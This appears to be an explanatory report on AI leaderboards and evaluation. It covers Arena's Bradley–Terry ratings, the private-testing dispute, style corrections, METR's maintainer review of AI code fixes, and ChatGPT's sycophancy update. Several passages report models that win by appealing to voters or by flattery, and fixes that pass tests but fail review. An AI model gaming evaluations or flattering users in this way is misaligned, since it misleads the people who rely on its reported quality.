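Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now just Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to a prompt they have written and asks which is better. It doesn't rank models by their average win rate, because some face stronger opponents than others. Instead it fits the Bradley–Terry formula, which also links a reward model's scores to contributors' choices. On the scale used for chess ratings, the formula is

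P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

where RA and RB are the two models' ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time. The site can also compare models that have never met. If A is 100 points above C and B is 40 points above C, then A is 60 points above B and should beat it 59% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out that this works only if the comparisons are a fair sample and models' strengths fall along a single scale.

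The leading models now have very similar ratings. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the text ranking for 5 to 11 October 2026, in which Gemini 4 Argon came first with 1525 points. It was 18 points ahead of the new Claude Opus 5.5, which gives it an expected win rate of 53% against that model. Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the ranking in February, had 1504 points, three fewer than Opus 5.5, and that difference is well within the margin of error.

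In the ranking for building web pages, first and fourth place were 58 points apart, compared with 21 in the text ranking. Voters may find it easier to judge a web page because they can see whether it works. The models may also differ more in their ability at this task.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

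Picking the best of several scores inflates a rating even if the versions are identical, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. If the errors are independent and normally distributed,

expected inflation = standard error × k

where k is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice. It scored 1069 the first time and 1052 the second, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by submitting several versions and publishing only the best score. The margins were about 20 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 10, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high by chance.

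The gain from picking the best of several versions depends on how many votes each version gets. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a gain of 50 to 100 points, but Arena objected that this depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions' scores varied. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its recently published margins of error support a similar figure. A rating based on 4,892 votes has a margin of 9 points, which implies a standard error of about 5.9 points at 3,000 votes and a gain of 13 points for the best of 50 versions.

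Arena also said that new votes make the bias disappear. If 3,000 lucky votes inflate a model's rating by 11 points and it then receives 27,000 more votes, the bias shrinks to about one point.

However, new votes don't remove a real difference in what voters like. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests, and the versions scored 1097 and 1059. Arena considers finding the more popular version a useful service to developers. It is useful if voters prefer better answers, but a developer who picks the most popular of 27 versions also selects for the voters' mistakes. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, picking the language model's answer that the reward model scored highest also selected for the reward model's mistakes.

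Meta submitted to Arena an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was changing its rules. In a later post, he criticised Arena's initial response to the study for ignoring the central complaint, that developers could discard low scores without anyone knowing.

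The two sides also disagreed about which developers benefit from the site's data. Arena accused the researchers of saying that open models received only 8.8% of it, and put the correct figure at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

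These data are valuable to developers. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result can't show how much a model would gain in the public ranking. The result is still good evidence that a model can learn to do well on this kind of prompt without becoming much better in general.

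### Correcting for length, formatting and tone

A voter may choose an answer because it is longer or has neater headings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site estimates such effects and removes them from the ratings. For length, they add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula based on

length difference = (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

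The style correction measures the difference in length between two answers as a share of their combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. The fitted formula estimates how much this difference helps an answer win, and each model's corrected rating is its estimated strength when both answers have the same style. The formula has separate terms for headings, lists and bold text, but length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

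A later analysis by Arena also corrected its ranking for emoji and emotional tone, and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell as a result. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers did so 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask the chatbot to insult them.

These corrections can remove real differences in quality. A longer answer to the home-sale question might win because it explains the exception for people who moved for work. If good models tend to write such answers, the correction will treat part of their quality as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would like to run randomised trials. The lawyers' experiment, in which researchers lengthened the weaker answers, shows what such a trial can reveal.

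### The ranking's present rules

Arena has tightened some of its rules since the dispute. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that developers tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label after its release until it has enough new votes. If its score appears before the public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Developers may still test several versions privately and receive the results, which Arena does not publish. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and setting a public limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time.

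The site also cleans its votes more thoroughly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it began discarding about 10% of votes because their prompts were repetitive, and up to 4% because users had tried to find out which model they were talking to. In September 2025 it added a filter for people whose voting looked arbitrary.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons, which brought in longer and harder prompts. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases.

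A newer ranking relies partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again, but behaviour can also be misleading. One score measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to get credit, and one that was right the first time got none. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to count every turn it could judge.

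Arena has a financial interest in staying on good terms with the developers it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million. Scale AI has a similar conflict of interest, because it sells data to developers and runs a competing ranking based on comparisons inside a chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time, since users may prefer an answer simply because it arrived sooner.

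### Code that passes tests but not review

Careful human approval can be stricter than an automatic check. SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents on 500 real problems in open-source software, using automatic tests to decide whether each fix works. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review 296 fixes by five models and 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human fixes.

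METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. On average, the share of fixes that passed the tests was 34.9 points higher than the share that maintainers would accept, or 24.2 points higher after this adjustment. If P is the pass rate and M is the unadjusted share that maintainers would accept, then

P − M = 34.9

P − M/0.68 = 24.2

which gives a pass rate of about 58% and an acceptance share of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. With only 47 human fixes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 29 points, so uncertainty about the baseline doesn't explain it away.

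Maintainers rejected some fixes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the problem. Their approval therefore measures more than correctness, and their reviews also caught errors that the tests had missed. Few valid fixes failed the tests. When maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed, they found a valid one for only one of 27 problems.

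This is the reverse of Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which students approved programs that failed thorough tests. The maintainers knew the software well and were used to maintaining the code they accepted. The changes they judged were also short. The human fixes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study, in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which probably encouraged care.

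The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current models. As models improved, the adjusted acceptance share rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but this result was weak and depended on which models METR included.

### Tracing a cause in a live product

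Sycophancy in ChatGPT became conspicuous when OpenAI released the April update, so the update very likely caused it. But the thumbs reward, the memory changes and the new data arrived together, so the timing doesn't show which of them was responsible. To separate their effects, OpenAI could train a model with each combination of the three, which would take eight versions. Outsiders can't run that experiment.

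If Arena puts each model on the left or right at random, a general preference for the left can't come from the quality of the answers. Arena can't randomize length without rewriting the answers, so the effect of length is less certain.

Comparisons also go wrong when people choose whether to take part. In a separate study, METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but many declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this made the speedup look smaller than it was. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

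A product's output approval rate can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 70 of 100 users approve of a flattering model's answers, and 10 of the 30 who don't approve stop using it. The rate rises from 70% to 78% (70 of 90), although nobody has changed their mind. A developer can avoid this bias by tracking everyone it first assigned to each version, including the people who leave.
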